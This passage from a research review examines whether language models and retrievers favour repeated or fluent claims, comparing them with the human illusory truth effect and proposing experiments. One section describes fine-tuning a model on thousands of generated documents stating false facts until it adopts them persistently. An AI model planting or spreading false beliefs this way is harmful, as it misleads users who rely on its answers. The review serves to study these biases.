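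Perplexity is only one possible reason. Llama-2-13B's passages shared more words with the questions than retrieved passages of similar length. On one set of questions, the overlap was 0.186 for written passages and 0.116 for retrieved ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Search systems also cut pages into pieces, which can leave a retrieved passage incomplete. Tan and colleagues identify both similarity to the question and completeness as causes. The role of similarity is consistent with the strong effect of relevance that Wan and colleagues found.

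Model-written text may also have an advantage before a model reads it. Several retrievers, the parts of search systems that score documents for relevance, score model-written versions of documents higher than the human originals. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, attribute this to perplexity. They had Llama-2 rewrite documents at different temperatures, which changed how predictable the wording was but mostly preserved the meaning. In three collections, lower average perplexity went with higher average relevance scores, with correlations stronger than −0.8.

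This comes closer to varying perplexity than any of the studies of judges. But those correlations are between averages for each temperature, so they do not show how closely the two are related across individual documents. Temperature may also change details and word choices that a retriever is right to use.

Wang and colleagues then estimated the effect of perplexity on the relevance score with a statistical method that uses a document's source, human or model, to predict its perplexity. Across six retrievers and three collections, 16 of the 18 estimates were negative, meaning that lower perplexity went with a higher score, and 10 were statistically significant. The method isolates the effect of perplexity only if rewriting affects the relevance score through perplexity alone.

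That assumption is hard to accept. If rewriting lowers perplexity by 5 and raises the relevance score by 1, the method estimates that each point of perplexity lowers the score by 0.2. It would give the same estimate if the retriever had ignored perplexity and responded only to clearer vocabulary.

Later work casts doubt on the explanation. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) measured predictability using each retriever itself instead of a separate model. The retrievers did not consistently score the more predictable version higher, and their preference for model-written text depended on their training. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) suggests that training could produce this preference when the relevant passages in the data are more fluent than the irrelevant ones, because a retriever can then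 learn to use fluency as a sign of relevance.

Retrievers also favour repetition within a document. Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Masking or Mitigating?*, compared pairs of documents that both contained the answer, but one mentioned the person or thing in question more often. Six retrievers tended to score the document with more mentions higher, by about 0.37 standard deviations on average, compared with about 1.1 for a preference for shorter documents. The effect of repetition fell by more than half when a language model reworded the search query. The extra mentions may have made the document's topic clearer, so this is not a test of perplexity.

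A retriever's relevance scores can determine which claims a model sees, even though they don't measure whether those claims are true. If a search returns only a few pages about Aldmoor, a retriever that ranks model-written text higher might include a rewritten page giving 1968 and leave out a human-written page giving 1974. The model would then answer "1968" because it had seen no other year.

People may find polished falsehoods convincing too. In an experiment with 81 participants, *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) found no reliable difference between average ratings of fluent false text and true text when readers had no other signals. But this result does not show that fluency made the false text convincing. Showing that would require comparing it with the same claims in less fluent wording.

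### Varying predictability without changing the claim

Wang and colleagues changed perplexity by rewriting texts, then measured relevance rather than whether a model accepted a claim. Zhou and colleagues did measure choices between true and false answers, but they did not change perplexity independently. Neither study shows whether a model becomes more likely to accept a claim because the text is easier to predict.

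A direct test could use two pages about Aldmoor that state the same facts except for the founding year. One page would use common wording and the other unusual wording, and the researchers would swap the years between the pages in half of the trials. They would use the tested model to measure each page's perplexity, excluding the year. If predictable wording matters, the model should favour whichever year appears on the page with lower perplexity. The pages would need to be equally similar to the question, because relevance had a much larger effect than perplexity in the web-page experiments.

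Measuring perplexity would also make the test of repetition with reworded copies more precise. Researchers could repeat the 1968 page in wordings that are increasingly hard for the model to predict, and check whether the model leans less towards 1968 as the copy's perplexity rises.

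## Whether models inherit these biases from human text

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume in *CogBias* that human writing reflects cognitive biases and that models trained on it may acquire them. Schuster and colleagues likewise take the position that models learn human preferences for credible sources from their training data. Neither group tested the idea.

For repetition bias, the argument has four premises:

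1. Human text carries traces of the illusory truth effect.
2. Training a model to predict that text reproduces the traces.
3. Later tuning preserves them.
4. They cause the model to lean towards repeated claims when documents conflict.

The argument depends on all four, because a model could favour repeated text for reasons unrelated to human psychology, or it could learn a human bias that does not affect how it reads search results.

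### What human text reveals about repetition

The first premise is the hardest to defend. To learn the illusory truth effect from text, a model would need examples of both the repetition and the rise in belief that follows it, but writers rarely record the repetition. Suppose a journalist reads three times that Aldmoor Instruments dates from 1968, comes to believe it, and puts the year in an article without mentioning the three readings. A journalist who had found the year in the company's records might write exactly the same sentence.

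Some other biases leave clearer traces in text than the illusory truth effect does. People tend to prefer a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing. An article about the treatment may contain both the description and the writer's verdict, so a model could learn the link between them. With the illusory truth effect, the cause is the writer's earlier exposure to a claim, which the article usually doesn't mention.

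The effect could still change how often a claim appears in text, because writers who believe a claim more after reading it repeatedly are more likely to state it themselves. The training data would then contain more pages that give 1968, and a model might learn to answer "1968". But learning that one answer need not make the model favour the repeated claim in two documents about some other company.

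Some texts do show people coming to believe a claim after hearing it repeatedly. Psychology papers describe the effect, characters in novels accept a rumour after hearing it many times, and people in online discussions sometimes change their minds after several others make the same point. A model could learn from such passages how people respond to repetition. These passages are presumably rare, though, and people in discussions usually give reasons as well as repeating a point.

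Repetition within a single document is far more common. A page that gives 1968 as Aldmoor's founding year will usually give the same year at later mentions. Suppose that after giving a year once, 95% of pages give the same year at the next mention, and that after giving it twice, 99% do. A model that predicts these pages well must raise its probability for 1968 from 95% to 99% after the second mention. This correctly predicts the page's next words, whether or not the company was founded in 1968. Articles that repeat a myth to debunk it are an exception, but they usually make clear that the claim is false.

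This pattern would exist even if people were immune to the illusory truth effect, because most writers don't contradict themselves within a page. A model could therefore learn it from human text without inheriting a human bias. The pattern becomes misleading when software puts several documents into one context and the model treats them as the work of one author.

### Base models and tuned models

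The second premise is plausible for any pattern the text contains, because learning the pattern helps a model predict text, even if the pattern is a poor guide to truth. Evidence on the third premise comes mostly from studies of other biases.

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared base models with tuned versions of them. They tested for the certainty effect, a preference for a sure gain over a risky one that is worth more on average, and belief bias, a tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. They also tested for the decoy effect, in which an option becomes more popular when a clearly worse alternative to it is added.

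Each test compared prompts designed to trigger the bias with similar prompts that were not. The bias score is the share of target answers in the first group minus the share in the second. If a model gives the target answer to 90% of the triggering prompts and 70% of the others, its score is 0.20.

| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
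| GPT-3 davinci (base) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| text-davinci-002 (tuned) | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| text-davinci-003 (tuned, with human ratings) | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 (base) | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 (tuned) | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral-7B (base) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct (tuned) | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The tuned versions scored higher on all these measures, although the difference between T5 and Flan-T5 on the certainty effect was not significant. Results for the decoy effect were mixed.

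A base model with a low score may still be biased, because it may not be doing the task. In the decoy test, the base version of GPT-3 picked the last option almost every time, whatever the options were. Itzhak and colleagues therefore also put a few unrelated examples before each question, such as a choice between a white and a black shirt. With these examples, the base version of Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about what the tuned version had scored without them. The examples are unlikely to have taught the model to prefer sure gains, so it probably had that tendency before tuning. The other base models still scored low with the examples.

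Text-davinci-003 is also the model in which Griffin and colleagues found an illusory truth effect. They tested only this version of GPT-3, which Bouleimen and colleagues describe as deprecated. Testing all three versions might have shown at which stage the effect appeared.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to separate the base model's influence from that of the tuning data. They tuned each of two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on two sets of instructions, Tulu-2 and Flan. Because chance also affects training, they ran each combination with three random seeds, producing 12 models. They then measured 32 biases in each model and checked which models had similar scores.

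Models with the same base resembled each other more than models with the same tuning data did. On a measure of grouping that runs from −1 to 1, sorting the models by base scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for sorting by tuning data and 0.014 for sorting at random. The same pattern appeared in six models that other developers had built from Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. But the groups were loose, since models with different bases were on average only about 12% farther apart than models with the same base.

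This fits with the earlier result if tuning brings out tendencies that the base model already has. It does not show that those tendencies come from human text, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in training data, and any of these differences could explain why models with the same base are alike. Isolating the effect of the text would require training one architecture on different collections, which Itzhak and colleagues considered too expensive.

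Neither study tested the illusory truth effect. The closest of the 32 biases is the bandwagon effect, in which people adopt a belief because others hold it. The table shows the bandwagon scores for the 12 models.

| Base model and tuning data | Scores for the three seeds | Average |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, Tulu-2 | 0.02, 0.27, −0.02 | 0.09 |
| OLMo, Flan | 0.12, −0.01, 0.23 | 0.12 |
| T5, Tulu-2 | 0.02, 0.10, 0.31 | 0.15 |
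| T5, Flan | −0.05, 0.05, 0.03 | 0.01 |

Changing only the random seed moved the repetition bias score by as much as 0.29, while the four averages differ by at most 0.14. Neither the base model nor the tuning data consistently influenced this bias, so a finding about the overall pattern of 32 biases may not hold for it.

Tuning does not always preserve a bias towards repeated text. Schuster and colleagues removed most of this bias from a small Gemma model by combining training with a prompt. Without results from the base versions of their 13 models, it is unknown whether ordinary tuning preserved, strengthened or created the bias in those models.

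### Other explanations for repetition bias

Even if models learn human biases, their behaviour when documents conflict may have another cause. For example, models may be copying from their context, since induction heads make a repeated sequence more likely to continue as it did before. Models could learn this from any repetitive training data, including computer code. If copying is the cause, base models should show the bias too, exact copies should have more effect than paraphrases, and the meaning of the text should matter little.

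A simple test would be to ask a model which founding year is wrong. If reading 1968 twice makes the model treat that year as more likely to be correct, it should name 1968 as the wrong year less often. If repetition only makes the model more likely to write "1968", it should name 1968 more often. The model would have to write out the year rather than pick a lettered option, because copying affects a choice between letters less directly.

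Alternatively, models may be making a reasonable inference, since repetition of unknown origin deserves some weight. If so, their lean toward repeated claims should disappear when they are told that one report copies another, and grow when the sources are independent. But the two small models tested by Metales and colleagues accepted claims about as often after a note that the reports were reprints, and the models tested by Schuster and colleagues responded much more to a second copy of a table than to a second named source. The explanation could still hold for models that make better use of information about sources.

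Models may also be imitating people who answer surveys. In that case, the effect should be strongest when the prompt resembles a psychology experiment and weaker when the model has no human role. A role can affect what a model does later in a session. When Bouleimen and colleagues asked GPT-5-nano to rate claims, for example, it sometimes kept reacting to them as a Twitter user, although this and refusals together affected only 151 of its 48,000 ratings. But four models with the same role responded to repetition in different ways, so the role alone does not determine the effect. Imitation also poorly explains why models lean towards repeated tables, because choosing between two tables of company data is not much like answering a trivia survey.

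The human ratings used in tuning could also teach models to favour repeated claims. Suppose a person rates possible answers to a prompt that contains three pages about Aldmoor, two of which give 1968. After reading 1968 twice, the rater may find it more convincing and score that answer higher. Unlike the journalist's article, the data then contain both the repetition and the judgment. So if models have inherited the illusory truth effect itself, ratings are a more plausible source than ordinary text.

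Unbiased raters could produce the same result, for instance by rewarding answers that agree with most of the documents. In either case, a model should favor repeated text more after training on ratings than before. The certainty effect was stronger in text-davinci-003 than in text-davinci-002, but that is a different bias, and the two models may differ in other ways.

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only cause.

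| Explanation | In a base model | After a note that the reports are copies | In a task unlike a survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns within documents | Bias present | Little change | Bias present |
| Copying within the context | Bias present | Little change | Bias present |
| Reasonable inference | Bias possible | Bias disappears | Bias present |
| Imitation of survey respondents | Bias present if the prompt resembles a survey | Bias shrinks about as much as in people | Bias weak or absent |
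| Human ratings in tuning | Bias weak or absent | Depends on what raters rewarded | Bias present |

### Experiments that could separate the causes

The easiest experiment would repeat the tests by Schuster and colleagues on base models. Their method uses the probabilities of two answers, so the model doesn't have to write a usable reply. The developers of all 13 models have released base versions. As in the experiment with Mistral, researchers should add a few unrelated examples so that a base model does not seem unbiased only because it fails to recognise a multiple-choice question. If the base models lean towards repeated tables as strongly as the tuned ones, human ratings cannot be the main cause.

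A base model that shows the bias could still have learned it from patterns within documents or from copying. To separate these explanations, researchers could train small models from scratch on documents about invented companies. Each document would contain three reports of a company's founding year, two that agree and one that differs, followed by an official entry with the correct year. The repeated year would match the official entry 80% of the time in one collection of documents, 50% in a second and 20% in a third.

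If models learn from their training text how far to trust repetition, only the model trained on the first collection should favour the repeated year, and the model trained on the third should favour the other year. If all three models favour the repeated year, copying is the more likely cause. The third collection resembles Unkelbach's experiments, in which participants learned to treat ease of reading as a sign of falsehood.

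Comparing how different models represent a bias internally is less informative. Huang and colleagues found directions in the internal activity of a Llama and a Qwen model that separated prompts encouraging a bias from prompts warning against it. The directions in the two models were almost unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.01 on a scale where 1 means identical. But two networks trained separately can represent the same thing in different directions, so the low similarity doesn't rule out a common origin in human text.

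### How often a claim appears in training data

Repetition in training data is separate from repetition in the context. The simplest expectation is that a model gives each claim a probability that matches how often it appeared in training. Suppose 100 pages in the training data give a founding year for Aldmoor, and 50 of them give the correct year, 1974. If the other 50 are spread evenly over ten wrong years, the model gives 1974 a probability of 50% and each wrong year 5%. It will usually answer correctly if it picks the most likely year, even though it gives true claims no extra weight. If the 50 wrong pages all copied 1968 from one another, 1968 and 1974 each get 50%.

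Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training adds any preference for correct answers beyond these frequencies. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then computed

share = *P*(correct)/[*P*(correct) + sum of *P*(each possible wrong solution)].

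A model that only reproduces frequencies scores 50%, however many wrong solutions are possible. Comparing the correct solution with a single wrong one would make the model look better than it is, as in the example with ten wrong years.

When the errors were random, the largest of the main models, with 86 million parameters, slightly favoured the correct solutions, giving them a share of 59.0%. It showed no preference for them when the errors all followed one consistent false rule. Their share was then 48.8%, or 49.3% among problems whose solutions were equally long. Smaller models showed no preference for correct solutions in either case.

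Consistency does not fully explain the difference, because the correct solutions had a 55.6% share with another kind of false rule. In further tests on models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, their share fell from about 55% to 43% when the model could learn which wrong solution went with which problem.

These results concern mathematics, where a model can learn a rule that produces the correct answer. No rule produces Aldmoor's founding year, so even the small advantage over random errors may not carry over. That would leave only frequency and any other clues in the pages. Krestnikov kept the frequencies equal in these tests, so they do not show how quickly a model comes to favor a false claim as the claim becomes more common.

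### Training a model on false claims

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, varied the amount of false text directly. They chose 24 false claims, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F), and had a language model write news articles, textbooks and other documents that presented each claim as true. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a tuned model, on 40,000 documents about one claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The false documents averaged about 500 tokens, or about 20 million tokens in total.

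The model often treated the claims as real knowledge. For example, it used the false baking temperature when asked to write code for a smart oven. It generally kept to plausible false claims even after a prompt warned that it had just been trained on something false, or after another model had argued against them for four turns. When Slocum and colleagues put a claim in the prompt instead of the training data, the model also used it, but gave it up much more readily when challenged. Training on a claim can therefore influence a model more lastingly than including it in the prompt.

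Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were less stable. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could recognise it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probability a model gave to a false claim before training on it accounted for around 60% of the variation, on most measures, in how far the model accepted the claim afterwards.

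Slocum and colleagues also tested 500, 2,000 and 10,000 documents per claim. Models typically came to accept a claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and further documents increased acceptance more for implausible claims than for plausible ones.

Repeating the same documents was often as effective as adding new ones. In one comparison, Slocum and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed but used fewer different documents, so the model saw each one more often. With 2,000 documents instead of 40,000, for example, it would see each about 20 times. Using fewer documents did not reduce the model's acceptance of plausible claims, but its acceptance of one blatantly false claim fell from 80% to 50%.

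Paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents when the questions asked directly about the claim, but less well when the model had to reason from it, for instance to estimate the cost of maintaining a bakery's equipment. Apparently, a model can learn to state a claim from repeated versions of one text but needs to see it in different settings to connect it with other knowledge.

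The apparent credibility of the sources made little difference. Replacing the people and institutions in the documents with famous ones, invented ones or none at all did not noticeably change acceptance. By contrast, models preferred government sources when they read conflicting tables in the context. The insensitivity to sources looks more like what happens when people forget where they read something, but the model may never have linked the claim to its source.

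### How close this comes to human repetition over weeks

Training a model on a claim resembles what Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino's students experienced more closely than repeating the claim in its context does. But the students read each repeated statement three times over four weeks, while the model generally accepted a claim only after training on thousands of documents that explained and supported it. A person who found the same baking temperature in thousands of textbooks and news articles would have good reason to believe it, so this is not the illusory truth effect. Showing the model the same 2,000 documents again is closer to the effect because the later passes add no evidence, but the first pass has already provided plenty of evidence.

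Another difference is that a person's memory of a claim can fade over two weeks, while a model's weights stay the same until someone trains it further. For a model, the nearest equivalent of a delay is more training on other text, which may weaken what it learned earlier.

To match the human experiment more closely, researchers could insert single sentences, such as "Aldmoor Instruments was founded in 1968", into the training data of a base model. Each claim would appear once, three times or ten times, with millions of tokens of ordinary text between repetitions. The researchers would then compare the probability that the model calls these claims true with the probability for similar claims it had never seen, immediately and again after further training.

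With an invented company, however, a higher probability could mean only that the model had learned the year, as it learns any other fact. The experiment should therefore include false statements about facts the model can already state correctly, as Fazio's experiments did with people. The result would be much closer to the human effect if a few repetitions made the model more likely to call such a statement true while it still answered a direct question correctly.

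## Whether human findings predict which model biases persist

Human findings could predict how models respond to repetition even if models did not inherit the illusory truth effect from human text. If they do, developers could start by testing new models under the conditions that strengthen or weaken the effect in people, instead of testing every possible condition.

A prediction from human findings about which model biases persist is useful only if someone states it before seeing the model's results, because the human literature is large enough that some study would fit almost any outcome. For example, one could cite Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019) if repetition raised a model's ratings of absurd claims, or a 2018 study of political headlines if it didn't.

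The prediction also has to differ from that of a simpler account. The simplest is that the model copies from its context, which requires no counterpart of familiarity or ease. If a result is 90% likely under both copying and the account based on the human literature, observing it leaves the odds between them unchanged. If it is 80% likely under the human account and 20% likely under copying, observing it multiplies the odds in favour of the human account by four. Both accounts predict that the model will lean towards 1968 after reading the Aldmoor page and its reprint, but only the human account predicts that the lean will disappear if the model first judges whether the page is true.

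### Nine predictions

The table compares nine findings about people with results from models. Most of the results come from Griffin and colleagues, Bouleimen and colleagues, Schuster and colleagues, Metales and colleagues, and Fastowski and Kasneci.

| Finding in people | Result in models | Score | Does copying predict it too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition raises rated truth | Clear rise in text-davinci-003, Gemma and Qwen; little in Llama; none in GPT-5-nano | Mixed | Yes |
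| The rise is specific to truth | Held for text-davinci-003; Gemma and Qwen raised their other ratings too | Mixed | No |
| Implausible claims gain more, or less (studies disagree) | Low-rated statements gained more in three of four newer models, but models adopt plausible errors more readily | Mixed | Unclear |
| Added repetitions bring less | Held for three of four models on trivia; in two small models, acceptance fell after the third copy | Mixed | Yes |
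| Delay weakens the effect | No test | Untested | Unclear |
| Judging truth first removes the effect | No rise in text-davinci-003, with a wide margin of error | Matched | No |
| Knowledge does not protect | Repeated falsehoods displaced known facts, but less easily than they filled gaps | Mixed | Yes |
| Credibility does not protect | All 13 models favoured a repeated social media table over a government one | Matched | Yes |
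| Ease without repetition also works | No test varied ease alone | Untested | No |

Kawada and Kellis found that models adopt a source's wrong answer more often when they had already given that answer some probability.

The match on credibility is weak evidence that models resemble people, because copying would also produce it. The match on judging truth first could be stronger evidence. Before testing text-davinci-003, Griffin and colleagues listed three findings about people: more exposures strengthen the effect, a longer interval weakens it, and rating a statement's truth at first exposure prevents it. They tested only the last, and the model's average rating matched the prediction. But the model could have produced the same result by copying its earlier rating from the prompt, so the evidence for the most distinctive match is an ambiguous test of one retired model.

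The prediction that only truth ratings rise held for text-davinci-003, but broader testing found it wrong for Gemma and Qwen. The human result and the older model's result gave no indication of this failure.

### Extra copies and known facts

Metales and colleagues varied the number of identical reports about invented people. The table shows the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

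| Identical reports | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 55% | 44% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 78% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 86% | 85% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's figures level off, much as people's ratings of trivia statements do. The figures for Llama and phi4 fall, which neither the human curve nor copying predicts. One human study found that readers grow suspicious when a newspaper interview repeats a claim, but counting the fall as a match would mean choosing that study after seeing the result.

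Longer prompts probably caused Llama's decline. When Metales and colleagues placed three copies among seven reports on other subjects, making the prompt as long as the one with ten copies, Llama accepted 40% of the claims, about the same as with ten copies. Prompt length could therefore explain the whole drop. It cannot explain phi4's decline, because phi4 accepted 93% of the claims in the same test. Some of phi4's answers to prompts with five or ten reports ran past the length limit and counted as rejections, but there were only 35 of these across all the conditions.

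Prior knowledge seems to weaken the effect of repetition more in models than in people. In Schmidt and Heck's experiments, repetition raised people's acceptance of both well-known and obscure falsehoods by about 10 percentage points. Metales and colleagues tested three models on false claims about facts that a language model had already learned. Three copies of a claim raised acceptance from 7% to 24% in phi4, from 6% to 31% in Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 6% to 16% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the claims were about invented people, three copies raised acceptance from almost zero to between 76% and 100%.

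The comparison is not entirely fair, since it starts from no report at all. A first report about an unknown person is real evidence, and a model should give it more weight than a report that contradicts a well-established fact. The models also resisted genuine updates to known facts about as much as they resisted lies. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted only 11% of the updates after three copies. The same resistance could keep a model from accepting a correction to Aldmoor's founding date.

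### Newer and larger models

A bias persists if it still appears in newer and larger models, in models that reason step by step, when models are told to avoid it, and after retraining. No published study seems to have tracked the illusory truth effect across several generations of one model family. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, from 2022, showed the effect and GPT-5-nano, from 2025, did not, but the two models differ in so many ways that the different results may have nothing to do with their ages.

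Repetition bias between conflicting documents has been more persistent. Schuster and colleagues found it in all 13 models they studied, which ranged from 3 to 72 billion parameters, so increasing model size within that range does not remove it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared less affected than those models only when it couldn't answer "Unsure". When it had to choose between true and false, it already accepted most claims after one report, so three reprints made no reliable difference. When it could also answer "Unsure", it accepted 11% of the claims after one report, 59% after three reprints and 100% after three differently worded reports. Some increase was reasonable because each report named a different outlet. But a true-or-false test can make a model seem unaffected by repetition if it already accepts most claims after one report.

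No published experiment appears to have tested the leading models of 2026 for the illusory truth effect. In the closest study, Shao and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to combine reports from shared sources, which is more like a probability exercise than like judging a claim one has seen before.

### Other biases across generations

Studies of other biases offer indirect evidence, and their results are mixed. As Kraishan (2026) recounts in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) found that intuitive biases present in earlier GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the errors that earlier studies found on classic tests. Some of that improvement may come from familiarity with the tests, which appear with their answers in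 a great deal of published text.

Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, claim the opposite, that bias intensifies from one generation to the next. Their paper is a commentary on social and cognitive biases in general, not an experiment on repetition. Each claim could be true of different biases.

Recent models also differ greatly from one another. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) measured confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The effect was 42 percentage points in GPT-5.6 Sol, but in Claude Opus 5 it was −2 points, which chance could explain. It was also close to zero in Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5, but 15 points in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Knowing that people have confirmation bias, or that a model is new, would not have been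 enough to predict which of these models had a large effect.

*CogBias* (Huang and colleagues, April 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B for four families of bias, and all three models showed some bias in every family. For example, they picked the first option in opinion questions 77% to 79% of the time, compared with about 37% expected by chance. But the study included only one version of each model, so it cannot show whether biases persist from one generation to the next. It also did not test the effect of repeating claims, since its tasks covered topics such as anchoring, stereotypes and the order of options.

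The largest comparison of model sizes also omits the illusory truth effect. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models on many variants of 220 decision scenarios. They found biased answers in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases, with less bias on average in larger models. The size of that reduction is unclear. According to the abstract, a size above 32 billion parameters can reduce bias in 39.5% of cases, which would be a measure of how often size helps. The introduction instead describes a reduction of up to 39.5%, which would be a measure of how much it helps.

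### Step-by-step reasoning

Psychologists often attribute biases to fast, intuitive judgment that slower deliberation can correct. If the same were true of models, those that reason at length before answering would be less biased.

Kraishan tested this on six biases, using 30 scenarios and seven models from 2025 or later. Each scenario had a control version and a version with the biasing feature, both answered on a scale with *n* options. The bias score was

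*s* = *k* · (mean answer with the feature − mean answer without it)/(*n* − 1),

where *k* is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people. On an 11-point scale, a shift of two points in that direction gives a score of 0.2.

Reasoning did not reliably reduce the size of the bias in any of the models. Claude Haiku 4.5 gives the cleanest comparison because it can run with or without reasoning. It used no reasoning tokens in one condition and averaged between 437 and 620 in the others, but its bias stayed about the same size. The results do not cover very long reasoning, since the average for each model and scenario never exceeded about 3,400 tokens.

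Only anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it, shifted the models' answers in the human direction, with an average score of 0.163. People also tend to choose differently when a description stresses losses instead of gains, but this framing effect was reversed in the models, with an average score of −0.336. Three other biases also appeared reversed, but with five scenarios for each bias, the results were too uncertain to establish this. An audit that looked only for the human framing pattern would miss the models' reversed effect and wrongly conclude that the wording made no difference.

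These studies don't settle whether reasoning helps models resist repetition. Schuster and colleagues did not let their models reason, and Naphade told the models to reason only after they had answered. Gemini 2.5 Pro always reasons, but Metales and colleagues gave it the smallest budget it allows, 128 tokens. With a larger budget, a model might detect that two Aldmoor pages are identical. Running the same prompts with different budgets would be an easy way to test this.

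### Warnings, instructions and retraining

Warnings reduce the illusory truth effect in people but do not remove it. Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2017), in *Unveiling the truth*, told participants about the effect and asked them to avoid it. Jalbert, Newman and Schwarz (2020), in *Only half of what I'll tell you is true*, told participants before the exposure phase that some statements would be false. Both warnings narrowed the gap in judged truth between repeated and new statements.

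The nearest equivalent for models is Schuster and colleagues' instruction against repetition. It also came before the repeated material and weakened the bias, usually without eliminating it.

Information about where reports come from produces a different pattern. Metales and colleagues tried both their note that the reports were reprints and a table that listed the same original source for each report, without advice on how to use it. The results table below shows the share of false claims about invented people that each model accepted.

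| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies and the note | Three copies and the source table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% | 42% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 1% |

A model that counted the copies as one source would accept the claims as often as it did with one report, but none did. Llama and phi4 still accepted far more, and both Gemini models accepted fewer. With ten copies and the note, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell even further below its one-report rate, accepting only 20% of the claims. Learning that a report has been reprinted is no reason to believe it less than when it stood alone, so the note made the Gemini models too skeptical instead of too trusting.

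The human literature did not predict how the models responded to warnings. A warned person typically still leans a little towards repeated claims, whereas the models either ignored the warning or overreacted to it. The models differed even more when the copies were reworded. When the note described three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate fell from 100% to 36%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's was still 97%.

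The newest models follow instructions about sources closely, which can also make their answers worse. In one of Shao and colleagues' conditions, the errors in each source's reports were independent of one another, so every report deserved full weight. The researchers averaged the squared distances between the models' answers and the correct probabilities. Telling Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to count each source once raised this average by 0.044, equivalent to a typical error of about 21 percentage points. Following the rule perfectly would by itself produce an average of 0.044, so both models must have been almost exactly right before the instruction.

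Counting every report was correct in this condition, so it does not show how those models treat real copies. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, the same instruction made answers worse by 0.030 when the reports erred independently and better by 0.030 when each source's reports were exact copies. Whether to give a model this instruction therefore depends on the documents as well as the model.

The effects of instructions against other biases also vary. Huang and colleagues found that a prompt against bias made models' choices depend much less on the order of the options, improving their measure by 40.5 points out of 100. But a similar prompt lowered accuracy by 4.4 points on judgment tasks such as those with anchors. In Kraishan's experiment, asking models to restate every number in the prompt slightly reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, though chance could explain the result.

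Of the methods measured, retraining combined with a prompt has reduced repetition bias the most, and in Schuster and colleagues' small Gemma model the improvement carried over to new types of source. What people learn about clear print, however, has not reliably changed how they judge repeated statements. The bias may therefore be easier to remove from models than from people, although nobody has yet shown this for a large model or for reworded copies.

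### Spotting repetition used as persuasion

A model might also help readers by pointing out that an article keeps repeating a claim. In *BAIT*, Fettach and De Bie (2026) tested six recent models on this, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.5. In 50 English news articles, two trained annotators marked passages that could trigger any of nine biases in a reader, and a third person decided the final labels.

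An article counted as using illusory truth if it stated the same claim at least twice, in the same or different words, so that repetition could make the claim seem truer without evidence. For example, an article that says three times that a new tax will ruin small businesses would qualify, but one that discusses the tax from three angles would not.

The models' scores are no evidence that they can tell articles that use repetition from articles that do not. After seeing ten annotated examples, the models reached an average F1 score of 0.89. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged articles that really contain repeated claims with the share of articles containing repeated claims that the model flags. Because 45 of the 50 articles contained repeated claims, a program that answered "yes" every time would have an F1 of 2 · 45/(2 · 45 + 5), or 0.95, which is slightly better than the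 models did.

Finding the repeated passages is a better test, because a model cannot pass it by answering "yes". A prediction counted as correct if it grouped the statements of one claim together and overlapped sufficiently with the text in the final labels. The models' average F1 was 0.30. The task was also hard for the annotators, whose agreement on which words belonged to repeated claims was 0.62 on a more lenient measure. Across all nine biases, the best model scored 0.22 on the strict measure, compared with 0.50 when one annotator was scored against the other.

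The models received a one-line definition of each bias, while the annotators had a full codebook and practice rounds, so more guidance might raise the models' scores. Fettach and De Bie also did not request any reasoning mode. The labels record what the annotators thought could influence a reader, and no one measured whether readers believed the repeated claims more.

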